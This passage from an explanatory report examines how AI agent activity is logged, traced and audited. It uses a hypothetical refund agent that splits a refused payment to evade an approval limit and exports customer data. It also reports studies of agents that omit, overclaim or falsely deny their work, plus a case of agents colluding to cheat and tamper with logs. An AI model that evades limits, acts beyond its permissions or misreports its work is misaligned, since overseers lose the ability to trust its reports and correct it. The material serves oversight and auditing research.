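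A recorder at the payment system would capture all ten requests, with amounts and recipients, but its records would not show which session each request came from unless the request included an identifier. One approach in the survey addresses this by placing a shared gateway between agents and outside tools. The gateway links each action to information about who delegated and authorised it.

Recorders can also sit in the operating system, as AgentSight's probes do. On 30 October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) announced version 1.0 of a tool that monitors running Linux applications without changing their source code. It uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the core of the operating system. Such a recorder could record the script's network connections even if the harness logged only one command, but not what happened on another company's machines.

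Many agents now connect to outside tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (September 2026), Duraphe welcomes a recent addition that lets a company's existing identity system decide which agents may connect to what. But the protocol has no built-in standard for tracing or logging. The shop could therefore grant and revoke its agent's access to the payment system from one place, yet have no standard record of what the agent did with that access.

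OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for MCP that would close some of this gap. When the agent's side sends a request, it can pass along the trace identifier, and the tool's side can attach spans to the same trace. But Boyu Wang cautions that MCP products don't necessarily follow these conventions. If the payment company's server ignores the identifier, the shop has two logs that somebody must match by time and amount. If the harness and the MCP software both write a span for one refund, the refund may appear twice in the trace.

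### Three ways to record more

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that records an agent's activity without changes to the agent's own code. The package wraps the agent's methods, the named routines in its program, so that each one logs an entry when it starts and another when it finishes or fails. It sorts entries into three groups. Operational entries cover the methods, cognitive entries cover the model's prompts, outputs and visible reasoning, and contextual entries cover contact with databases, files and web services. Shared identifiers link the groups, so a reader can follow a piece of reasoning to the database query that came after it.

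What AgentTrace can record depends on what reaches its wrapper. It extracts reasoning only when the model returns it in a marked passage. It stores summaries of arguments and results, and the paper mentions details such as the number of arguments and the type of the result. A summary like that would show that `issue_refund` received two arguments but not that one of them was 160.

A fault in AgentTrace's logging also never blocks the agent. This prevents a full disk from stopping the shop's refunds, but it means that a refund can go through without a log entry. A cautious shop might prefer to refuse any refund it can't log. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the design but don't test whether its logs help anyone find a fault.

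TRACE, a framework for experiments on agents, records far more. Hagar (2026) built it on Pi, an open-source harness, and describes it in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*. Before each call to the model, TRACE saves the complete text the harness has assembled and the exact request sent to the provider. It also saves the tool definitions and calls, any changes to files in the workspace, and each step by which a stored memory about the user entered the text. The agent cannot access the logging extension.

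Hagar's experiment is a good reason to want all this. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, using the same ten search results for each question, in 3,000 trials. In some trials, the harness inserted a one-sentence memory about the user in a message hidden from the user. When the memory was that the user liked a publisher, the share of answers with that publisher among the first three sources rose by 33 to 39 percentage points. Another memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election. With that memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of answers, up from 24% without it.

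A list of tool calls would not contain the sentence that caused these shifts. Default OpenTelemetry spans would omit it too, because they don't include message text. The full text alone wouldn't have shown that the memory mattered. Hagar established that by running the same questions with and without the memory, ten times for each model. A shop can rarely do this with a live session, though it could rerun the refund task on test accounts with the $200 rule worded differently. TRACE doesn't try to reproduce commercial products, and Hagar could save everything partly because the experiment's users were imaginary.

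A harness can also require the agent to explain each command before running it. The command tool rejects a request unless it includes both a written reason and a label from a short fixed list. The labels might cover gathering information, making a lasting change, testing a belief, checking finished work, preparing for a later step, undoing a mistake and cleaning up. The harness saves each label and reason in a journal with the command and its outcome.

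Because the labels are standard, software can compare them with the commands. If the shop's agent labelled its export as gathering information, the harness could refuse the call because it would write a file. The reasons may also expose a mistaken belief early, such as the agent's assumption that the limit applies only to single payments. But the agent writes both the label and the reason, and it can give a plausible reason for a bad action. A fixed list of labels also hides differences within each category. Calls 11 and 12 would count as lasting changes, just like the eight ordinary refunds.

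The three designs would therefore help with different parts of the refund session. AgentTrace might preserve a visible remark about the manager, TRACE would show whether the $200 rule was in the model's context at call 11, and the journal would include a stated purpose for the export.

### What disappears after recording

Large systems often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. Suppose the shop keeps one trace in ten, chosen at random. There is then a 90% chance that the refund session vanishes completely. If the agent splits refunds in k separate sessions and the shop keeps a share p of its traces, the chance that at least one of those sessions survives is

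1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 0.1, that chance reaches about 90% after 22 such sessions. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to capture a fault that recurs every day but a bad way to capture a single serious action.

Better methods for choosing which traces to keep help only somewhat. Software that decides at the start of a span whether to keep it can't take into account how the operation ends. For a tool call, the only field that OpenTelemetry calls for at that point is the operation name. Software that waits for the trace to finish can keep every trace containing an error, which would save the refund session because of the refusal at call 10. But an agent that split the payment from the start, without first requesting $320, would cause no error, and its trace might not be kept.

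Traces can also leave out parts of long values. OpenTelemetry lets recording software shorten messages while keeping their structure valid, and the systems that store traces have their own size limits. A shortened customer list could end after the fifth name and still pass every format check, so an investigator might conclude that the agent never retrieved the ninth customer.

Running totals lose detail in a less obvious way when they are split into too many categories. A shop that counts refunds by customer and outcome may exceed the number of combinations its software will track. Datadog (2026) explains that the software then puts the excess into a single overflow entry. The grand total stays correct, but the overflow entry drops every label, including whether a refund succeeded or failed. The shop would know how many refunds it had attempted but could no longer rely on its count of failures.

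Parts of a trace may also expire at different times. For busy live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping message content in a separate store and putting a reference to it in the span. If the two stores delete on different schedules, an auditor may find a span that refers to text the company has already erased. Before the June 2026 move, OpenTelemetry had not yet standardized how to write these references.

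An overseer may not notice any of these losses. OpenTelemetry's blog warned in November 2026 that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that reporting stopped.

### Should the content be off by default?

OpenTelemetry gives several reasons for leaving out instructions, messages and outputs. They are often large and expensive to store. They may contain personal data that the law protects, and a company may want different people to have access to user data than to routine performance data. Tool arguments can also contain secrets. If an agent puts a database password in a call, a full log would keep a readable copy of it.

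If the shop turned on every field for the refund session, the customer list from call 1 would enter its monitoring system, perhaps 15 times, and engineers with no need for it could read it. That would be much the same as what the shop's agent did in call 13. A log that large would also attract thieves, who could get the customer data, the payment data and any passwords by breaking into one system.

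However, an operator has to decide whether to record content before knowing which session will matter, and can't add it afterward. With default spans, the shop could learn that last Tuesday's ten refunds succeeded but would have to ask the payment company who got the money. Other agent actions may have no second record. If the agent had deleted a file instead of exporting one, the file's name might have existed only in the arguments missing from the trace.

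Storing the content separately addresses part of the privacy objection, because the shop can restrict who opens the content while leaving the spans open to its engineers. The shop still holds just as much personal data, though, and someone has to decide how long to keep it. Boyu Wang points out that OpenTelemetry leaves retention and access to whoever runs the system.

For many tasks, a trace can also record a few selected fields instead of all the message content or none of it. To catch the split refund, a monitor needs the amount, an approval reference and a code that stays the same for each customer without revealing who they are. The shop could add those three fields to every refund span and leave out the messages. That seems a better default for payments than either extreme, since it adds little overhead and exposes hardly anything. But each shop would define its own fields, so an auditor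 comparing ten shops might find that the approval field has different names and that some shops don't include one.

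## Does the log show who did what?

Even a log with every field switched on can credit an action to the wrong party, because testing software and simulated users can add entries alongside the agent's harness. Readers will tend to assume that the agent did everything listed unless each entry has its provenance, a record of who or what produced it and how. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found errors of this kind in HAL (Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard) and τ²-bench, two public leaderboards that rank AI agents by their test scores. Liu recomputed parts of both from their published files, without running any agents, and found no sign that anyone had lied.

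### Actions the agent never took

HAL runs agents on TAU-bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent handles flight bookings for a simulated customer. The test environment keeps a list of every action it executes. When a conversation ends, a grading program resets the data and runs the reference solution, a correct sequence of actions prepared in advance, in the same environment to compute what the bookings database should look like. The environment adds these actions to the same list, and HAL stored the whole list as the agent's actions.

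Liu compared the stored lists with the tool calls in the models' raw output and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the list showed the complete reference solution even though the agent had made no tool calls. Liu also replayed the stored actions to see whether they led to the reward that HAL had recorded. They did in 70% of the records whose reference solution had at least two actions, not counting any that ended the conversation. After Liu removed the grader's entries, that figure rose to 92%.

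The grader's entries usually come last, but not always, so cutting off the end of each list can miss them. When HAL's general-purpose agent transferred a customer to a human, the transfer triggered the grader, and the harness then added the agent's closing message after the grader's actions. In a first analysis, Liu looked for the reference solution only at the end of each record and missed 73 episodes where it was in the middle.

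The list was good enough for computing a score, but it became misleading when HAL reused it as a history of the agent's behaviour. Similarly, the clinic files that Garfinkel studied served the staff better than the researchers. The shop could make the same mistake if it tested its refund agent on dummy accounts and a checking program issued the correct refunds through the same tool. The log would then show nine proper refunds regardless of what the agent had done.

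### Wrong costs and missing grades

HAL reported wrong costs for many runs because it added up token usage across nested spans. For many model calls, the logging library wrote one span for an outer wrapper and another for the request inside it, and both contained the same token counts. Reported usage was exactly double the true amount in 70 of the 134 runs with logs and correct in 46. HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page listed one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, which Liu recomputed as $74.99, and both prices are plausible for 50 tasks. The doubling depended on how each agent's software called the model, so it also distorted comparisons of agents' value for money.

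Another error recorded ungraded work as failure. TAU-bench grades a conversation only if the agent closes it with a tool or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. HAL's general-purpose agent often sent a last message and exited without using the tool. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal, so the grader didn't run and the record showed a score of zero. The grader ran on only 51% of this agent's episodes, compared with 98% for an agent written specially for the benchmark.

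In HAL's published results, the general-purpose agent trails the other agent by 13 percentage points on the 41 tasks that involve the database. Liu graded the missing episodes by the benchmark's own rule, which raised the general-purpose agent's accuracy from 30% to 43% and closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that only required looking something up. The benchmark passes those whenever the database is unchanged, so an agent could pass by doing nothing. The rule is equally lenient for both agents, so the comparison between them is fairer than the scores. On tasks that required a change to the database, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose by less, from 28% to 33%. In 23 episodes of these tasks, it had made the required change but HAL had recorded a failure.

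The remaining error arose when τ²-bench graded old records with new code. In some telecom tests, the agent works alone and has the customer's tools as well as its own. The regrading command identified these tests by the agent's name, but four files used a slightly different name. For those files, the command rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools, so every replayed call to those tools returned a "not found" message. The command still printed scores, which were 59 to 82 points too low. A correct change to the grader can also move the rankings. One announced fix to the banking tests lifted Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

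Liu reported the HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three, and by then the site had notices about them. The archived records and cost figures were still unchanged on 3 November, so someone who downloaded the data earlier may never learn of the problem. The maintainers of τ²-bench had not replied by 3 November.

Liu proposes several cheap checks:

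- Publish the share of episodes that the grader actually scored.
- Add up costs from the outermost spans only, and print the ratio between that total and the total over all spans. A ratio of exactly two points to double counting.
- Label every action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's.
- Name the version of the grading code behind each score, and list the results that change in a regrade.
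- Put a file of known errors inside the archive, so that it travels with the data.

For agent logs in general, the label on each action is probably the most valuable of these, because it is easy to write at the time and laborious to reconstruct later. Liu had to decrypt archives and align thousands of records with raw model output. Two leaderboards are too few to establish how common such errors are, although Liu argues that many testing systems combine the same ingredients.

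### Chaining the entries together

A provenance label is of little use if someone can change it later. Tamper-evident logs use hashes to make such changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same data always produces the same hash, and a good hash function makes it practically impossible to find different data that produces it too. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, gives each log entry a sequence number, the previous entry's hash and its own hash, which is computed from the other two and the entry's contents.

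A toy version uses calls 10, 11 and 12 of the refund session. Each hash is the last three digits of the sum of 7 times the previous hash, the call number and the amount in dollars. The first entry has no previous hash, so the calculation uses 0.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Call 10: refund $320, refused | 7 × 0 + 10 + 320 = 330 | 330 |
| Call 11: refund $160, paid | 7 × 330 + 11 + 160 = 2,481 | 481 |
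| Call 12: refund $160, paid | 7 × 481 + 12 + 160 = 3,539 | 539 |

Suppose somebody at the shop later changes call 11 to $16, so that the ninth customer's refunds appear to total less than $200. The entry's hash should now be 337, but the log still shows 481. If the person corrects that hash, call 12's hash will be wrong, and should be 531. The person can correct that too, and the three entries will then be consistent with one another.

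An auditor can detect the rewrite by comparing the log with a record kept outside the operator's control. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), an article on an open-source logging package, describes a witness, an outside party that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. Here the witness would hold a count of 3 and a hash of 539. An auditor who recomputes the chain up to the third entry gets 531, and so knows that someone has changed the log since the witness stored those values. If someone deleted call 10 and rebuilt the chain, the log would have two entries and a final hash of 369, and neither number would match the witness's record.

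The toy function is far too weak for real use because adding exactly $1,000 to a refund leaves its hash unchanged, and it ignores whether the refund succeeded. *aiAuthZ* uses SHA-256, a standard function whose output can be up to 78 decimal digits long, and the hash covers the decision as well as the request. The operator can also erase old personal data without breaking the chain, because each entry's hash covers a fingerprint of the data instead of the stored copy.

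Each copy the witness takes protects only the log entries made before it. If the witness collects the latest hash at midnight, the shop has until then to rewrite a session from that morning. A witness that the shop runs gives a customer no assurance, because the shop could change both copies. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any append-only log that the operator controls.

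### What a valid chain leaves open

Suppose the harness had never logged the refusal at call 10. The chain would have started with call 11, with a hash of 171, and then call 12, with a hash of 369. The witness would have stored 2 and 369, and every later check would have succeeded. The chain can show that nobody has changed the entries since the witness copied the hash, but it can't show that the entries were true when written or that none were left out. If HAL had chained its records, the hashes would have preserved the grader's actions under the agent's name.

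*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found omissions like this in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call. It recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, yet the saved records looked complete. With one model, it rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs.

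Dai and colleagues also gave another harness, aider, a hash chain over its own log and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

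Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signing or chaining cannot fix this. Two versions of the refund session could produce the same log. In one, the log lists every refund. In the other, the agent also made an 11th refund without approval, and the harness left it out. Inspecting the log cannot distinguish the two, so anyone who declares from the log alone that every refund had the approval it needed would be wrong in the second case.

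For the same reason, such a claim is easier to disprove than to support. One payment that needed approval but has none in a complete approvals register is enough to show that the shop broke its rule. Showing that the shop always followed the rule requires evidence that no payment is missing from the record.

### Comparing two records

Evidence of who did what has to come from a record that the agent did not write. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the user, the agent and the outside service each keep their own record, linked by a shared identifier. They reason that an agent's record of itself may be useful for monitoring but cannot settle a dispute with a third party.

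Dai and colleagues built a second record and measured how much it helped. A separate program logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared this record with the harness's own log, and treated events missing from the harness's log as omissions and entries found only there as inventions or alterations.

On 84 runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 planted changes and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. It also caught all 28 of aider's false records. But the rules needed tuning. In an earlier set of runs, the researchers would have flagged 37 of 115 clean records if they had used only the exceptions they named beforehand. The runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so the method may need more work for an agent that runs for days across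 several companies.

Careful reading doesn't replace the second record. Dai and colleagues asked AI models to examine the logs and say which of their evidence came from something other than the agent's own words. The models overstated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points. If the shop's log contained the agent's statement that a manager had agreed to the split, a reader might likewise take it for a record of the manager's approval. (How accurate agents' own statements are is a separate matter.)

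The shop could find unlogged payments or files by comparing its action log with the payment company's records and any records the shared folder's host keeps. Call 10 reached neither system, so the shop would need a recorder between the harness and the model to discover that the call was missing from the log.

### Several agents and one account

A second record helps less if it doesn't identify the agent. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a company's mail system shows four emails from its agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth through an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao concludes that the available records aren't enough to tell which happened. A shop whose refund agent, billing agent and two clerks share one login at the payment company would have the same problem tracing a disputed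 refund. In a 2026 industry survey cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible human across all their systems.

Separate identifiers are the obvious improvement. Kasselman and co-authors (2026) describe how to add them to OAuth, the common system for letting one program use another on a person's behalf. The agent presents a token, or digital pass, that identifies both the agent and the user it is acting for. The payment company could then record that the refund agent, not the billing agent, made calls 11 and 12 for a particular clerk.

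The draft also requires more than a user's click on "yes" in the agent's own window to authorise an action. The agent has to connect that click to a permission from a separate authorisation server, which keeps its own record. But Zhao points out that the draft's minimum audit fields and OpenTelemetry's default fields both leave out details such as the recipient.

It becomes harder to tell who did what when agents pass work to one another. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows one agent's request to an outside service but not that another agent had assigned the task. Suppose the shop's complaints agent told its payments agent to refund the ninth customer in two halves. The payments agent's log might show two ordinary refunds, while the decision to split the refund appeared only in the complaints agent's message. Summaries can also hide who made a decision. *SARC* (2026), a framework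 for governing agents, warns that when a coordinating agent notes that "the agent decided" something, the note no longer shows whether that agent was following orders. It proposes that the coordinator's log keep the full details of who requested, planned and carried out each action.

OAuth works well when a user gives permission to one agent directly. *AI Identity* (2026) found no protocol that could prove which person had authorised a specific action three or four handovers later.

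### What signatures add

Signed delegation is an attempt to make each handover provable. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a matching public key. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a system for agents run by different companies, in which each company's software holds the secret key rather than the agent. The software signs a hash of each output it releases, and companies also sign a record when one company's agent gives a task to another's.

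If only the receiving company signs the handover of a task, someone who steals its key can falsely claim that any other company assigned it the task. Liu and Yu therefore require both companies to sign. In a test with working agents, all 30 genuine tasks passed verification, and the verifier rejected a false claim signed with only the receiving company's key. The average time per task rose from 771 to 813 milliseconds, so the added time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

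Several links remain unproved even so:

- The signature shows that a company's software released an output. It doesn't show why the agent produced it, so the software would also sign the output of an agent that was following an attacker's hidden instructions.
- A thief who steals both companies' keys can forge the handover.
- Actions outside the signed channel have no signature. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which describes an identity system in China, acknowledges that investigators must trace those by ordinary evidence.
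- The chain is only as good as its least verifiable member. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it.

Valid signatures also wouldn't have prevented the split refund, because calls 11 and 12 would both have carried proper credentials.

Identifiers and signatures also depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the agent. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but still didn't know which model was behind them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that the agents were OpenAI's. METR (2026),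 one of two outside groups that investigated, reports that even with access to OpenAI's data, investigators lacked records of some of the agents' communication and activity. Greenblatt (2026), of the other group, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that their efforts included attempts to tamper with logs.

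## How much of its work does an agent disclose in its own report?

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had logs to work through, but someone who gives an agent an ordinary task often reads only its closing message. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand over a task and come back to a report of what the agent changed and tested. A later agent may rely on the same report because it has no memory of the earlier session, so a mistake in the report can carry over into its work.

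Few people make up for omissions in an agent's report by reading the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews with 17 developers, who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of a full review.

### Counting what reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's work its report mentions, using 5,851 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection from developers who let a tool record their work. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls. An AI model split each agent's stated plans into steps and its final message into claims. The researchers then sorted the steps, claims and logged actions into the same six types: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, managing tasks or helper agents, and everything else.

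Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / (all actions)

Each claim can match at most one action. The refund agent's message contains two claims, that it refunded all nine customers and that it emailed them. These match two of the agent's 14 actions, so the omission is 1 − 2/14 = 0.857.

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a usable report, reports left out 90.6% of the agent's actions on average, mentioning about one in eleven. The true omission rate may be higher, because the AI model that matched the harder claims tended to credit the agents too readily. Omission was high whether or not the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, and only 1.6 percentage points higher when they did.

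The researchers also gave an AI model each report without its log and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They scored each list with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented entries. On this test, which they call recoverability, the mean score was 0.202.

Both results mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. A report with four claims about 59 actions must omit at least 1 − 4/59 = 0.932 of them. If a reader correctly inferred those four actions and no others, the F1 score would be 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.127, which is close to the median of 0.143. The scores show that a report is a poor substitute for a log, but not that agents are hiding anything.

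### Do reports follow the plan or the work?

Agents often state a plan and then do something else. The study measures this with divergence:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the sequence of planned steps, |P| is its length, and L is the sequence of logged actions. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of steps that appears in both P and L in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in order, and 1 if it carried out none. Extra actions don't affect the score, so if the refund agent planned to look up the customers, refund them and email them, and did so in that order, its divergence is 0 even though it never planned the export.

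In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, mean divergence from the plan was 0.357, and agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. This wasn't necessarily a bad sign, because developers were no more likely to correct the work when the agent had departed from its plan.

Repair measures whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work:

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

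Here R is the sequence of actions in the report. A positive score means the report fits the plan better than the log, and a negative score means the reverse. Suppose the refund agent had exported the list instead of sending the email, but still reported both the refunds and the email. If each kind of action counts as its own type, the plan contains both reported steps but the log contains only one of them, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

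Reports did not generally favour the plan. The median repair score across 2,327 sessions was exactly zero, and 38.7% of sessions had a positive score. But repair scores rose as agents diverged further from their plans (a rank correlation of 0.55). The median report fitted the log better when agents followed their plans exactly, while reports tended to fit the abandoned plan better when agents departed furthest from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this to Lucy Suchman's 1987 argument that people reconstruct afterwards much of the orderliness they see in planned action.

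Some of the correlation may come from how the two measures are calculated. A log with few types of action will tend to contain less of any plan, which raises divergence, and less of any report, which raises repair. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report, and the effect hardly shrank, but those controls don't account for the variety of actions in a log. The plans are also uncertain. In a hand check, 33 of the 171 plan steps that the model extracted weren't in the agent's text, and agents' formal task lists agreed poorly with the plans they wrote in prose. All the sessions involved coding, and 83% used one harness, Claude Code. The drift towards the plan is therefore plausible but still needs testing on other kinds of work.

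### Which omissions matter

A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log and no easier to read. Most of what agents leave out is routine, such as opening files and searching for text. Only 0.3% of the actions in the SWE-chat sessions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A report could mention all of these and still have an omission close to 1.

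Low omission can be just as misleading. Suppose a generous reader takes the refund agent's first claim to cover all ten successful payments. The report then accounts for 11 of the 14 actions, and omission falls to 3/14, or 0.214. The three missing actions are the customer query, the refusal and the export, and the shop's manager most needs to know about the last two.

An omission matters if the missing fact could change what the reader does next. By that test, a report should mention any refusal and how the agent got round it, any lasting change nobody asked for, any unfinished part of the task, any check that the agent skipped or that failed, and any security problem.

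Agents often leave parts of their work out of their own reports. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, gave 15 models a simple data-processing task in a folder containing a planted file with the same name as a standard Python module. Python programs load ready-made modules by name and may search the working folder first, so the planted file can run in place of the real module. The file wrote a harmless marker to disk and then loaded the real module, which let the task continue normally. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files.

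The planted code ran in 62 of 90 trials, and the agent's final report mentioned the security issue in only 13 of those 62. The agent had noted some risk in its earlier text in 46 of the 62 trials, so in at least 33 it noted a risk and then left it out of the report.

In three of the 13 reports that mentioned the issue, the agent denied that the code had run. The file histories showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those trials. A false denial can do more harm than silence because it gives the reader a reason to stop looking. The final state of the folder could also mislead, since agents had deleted or overwritten the marker in 10 of the 62 trials. The study can't establish whether the agents knew their denials were false. It also used a single harness and only six trials per model, so it is better evidence that such denials happen than of how often they happen.

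### When agents report work they did not do

An agent overclaims when it reports an action or a level of completion that its own transcript contradicts, regardless of intent and even if the finished work is good. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for overclaiming called OverclaimBench.

The researchers asked agents to review every file in a collection and to report how they had scoped the review. The five tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Every collection was small enough for the model to take in at once, and the researchers didn't sabotage any tools or tell the agents to conceal anything. Twelve models did 20 runs of each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as touched if at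 least one line unique to it appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. They also planted defects in the files to see what the agents would miss.

| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Agent missed files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Agent missed files and didn't disclose it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Agent missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

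Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. Of the reports from those incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading: 52.8% explicitly overclaimed and 27.5% did not mention the gap. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

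In a further experiment with six models, the researchers required agents to pass parts of the review to helper agents. The agents then covered more files, but when they left a review incomplete, their report on it was still misleading 83% to 100% of the time.

These rates don't describe everyday use. The researchers designed large, complex collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. An AI model also judged what each report had claimed. Still, the agents could have read the files or admitted that they hadn't.

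Agents' reports from real sessions also contain many false or unsupported claims. Yang, He and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat and compared them with the records of the work. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57. In a separate set of 339 claims, taken from cases where a user objected and the agent conceded, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. Most of the rest misdescribed a result, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

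The agents making these claims had often done real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had not pushed to the place the user was waiting on. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy when the health check had examined the previous version. Users needed another 4.3 messages on average to sort out a disputed claim.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger set of 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting featured in 22.58% of these episodes, not of all sessions. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so false reports may not have become more common in absolute terms. The method misses any false report that the developer believed.

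The three studies of real sessions share a data source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Tang and colleagues' data include 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat, which also supplied sessions for the other two studies. All of the sessions come from developers who made their logs public.

Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but overseers with limited time should probably concentrate on checking claims of success.

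### Linking claims to the log

One remedy is to connect every claim in a report to the log entries behind it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that does this for coding sessions. It copies the session's messages, tool calls and results without changing them. An AI model then groups these entries into steps and draws labelled links between them, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reader can follow the links from a claim in the final report back to a file or a test result. In one session, the links showed which of two test runs had covered which part of a new feature, a detail the agent's completion message left out.

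Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions but didn't test whether it helps people find errors. They warn that the model can draw the wrong links, so they keep the original entries visible beside the links.

A link can lead to a real entry that doesn't support the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this field, distinguishes a source that the agent cites from one that supports its statement. The refund agent's claim to have emailed the customers would link to call 14, which succeeded. But one successful email doesn't prove that all nine customers received it, so the reader would have to check the list of recipients.

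This problem can be common in research papers written by AI agents. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-checked numbers from 18 such papers against the agents' files. Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. Searching the files for each number would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Similarly, if the agent in the refund session reported that it had refunded $320 to the ninth customer, a search for "320" would find a match only in call 10, which the shop refused.

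Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. To guard against coincidence, it repeats the comparison with slightly altered numbers and certifies the original only if none of the altered ones matches as well. People agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But it certified only about 23% of all claims, and most of the rest were properly supported, so treating "not verified" as "false" would wrongly reject many sound claims.

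A language model can check more claims. Yang, He and colleagues' FaithDetector gives a model the report, the earlier records and a guide to common kinds of false claim. On 2,356 claims labelled by people, it found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model with only a one-line request found 60%. This is the best evidence that checking claims against records works, but it comes only from SWE-chat and doesn't show whether the results help readers make better decisions.

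All of these methods start from what the agent chose to write. The refund agent's message could pass them all, because its claim about the refunds is true and it doesn't mention the refusal or the export.

### Asking for a fuller report

Overseers can use a fixed template to request information that agents tend to leave out. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) compared ordinary requests with detailed written instructions in 64 runs of small programming tasks. The detailed instructions set out the agent's limits and the evidence it should return. With them, the share of reports that listed the changed files with reasons rose from 7% to 93%, and the share that stated known limitations rose from 0% to 80%. No agent described the remaining risks until a template required it, and then all four that used the template did. The detailed instructions increased token use by 13% and running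 time by 38%. Three AI reviewers judged the evidence in the reports to be better, but no people reviewed the reports.

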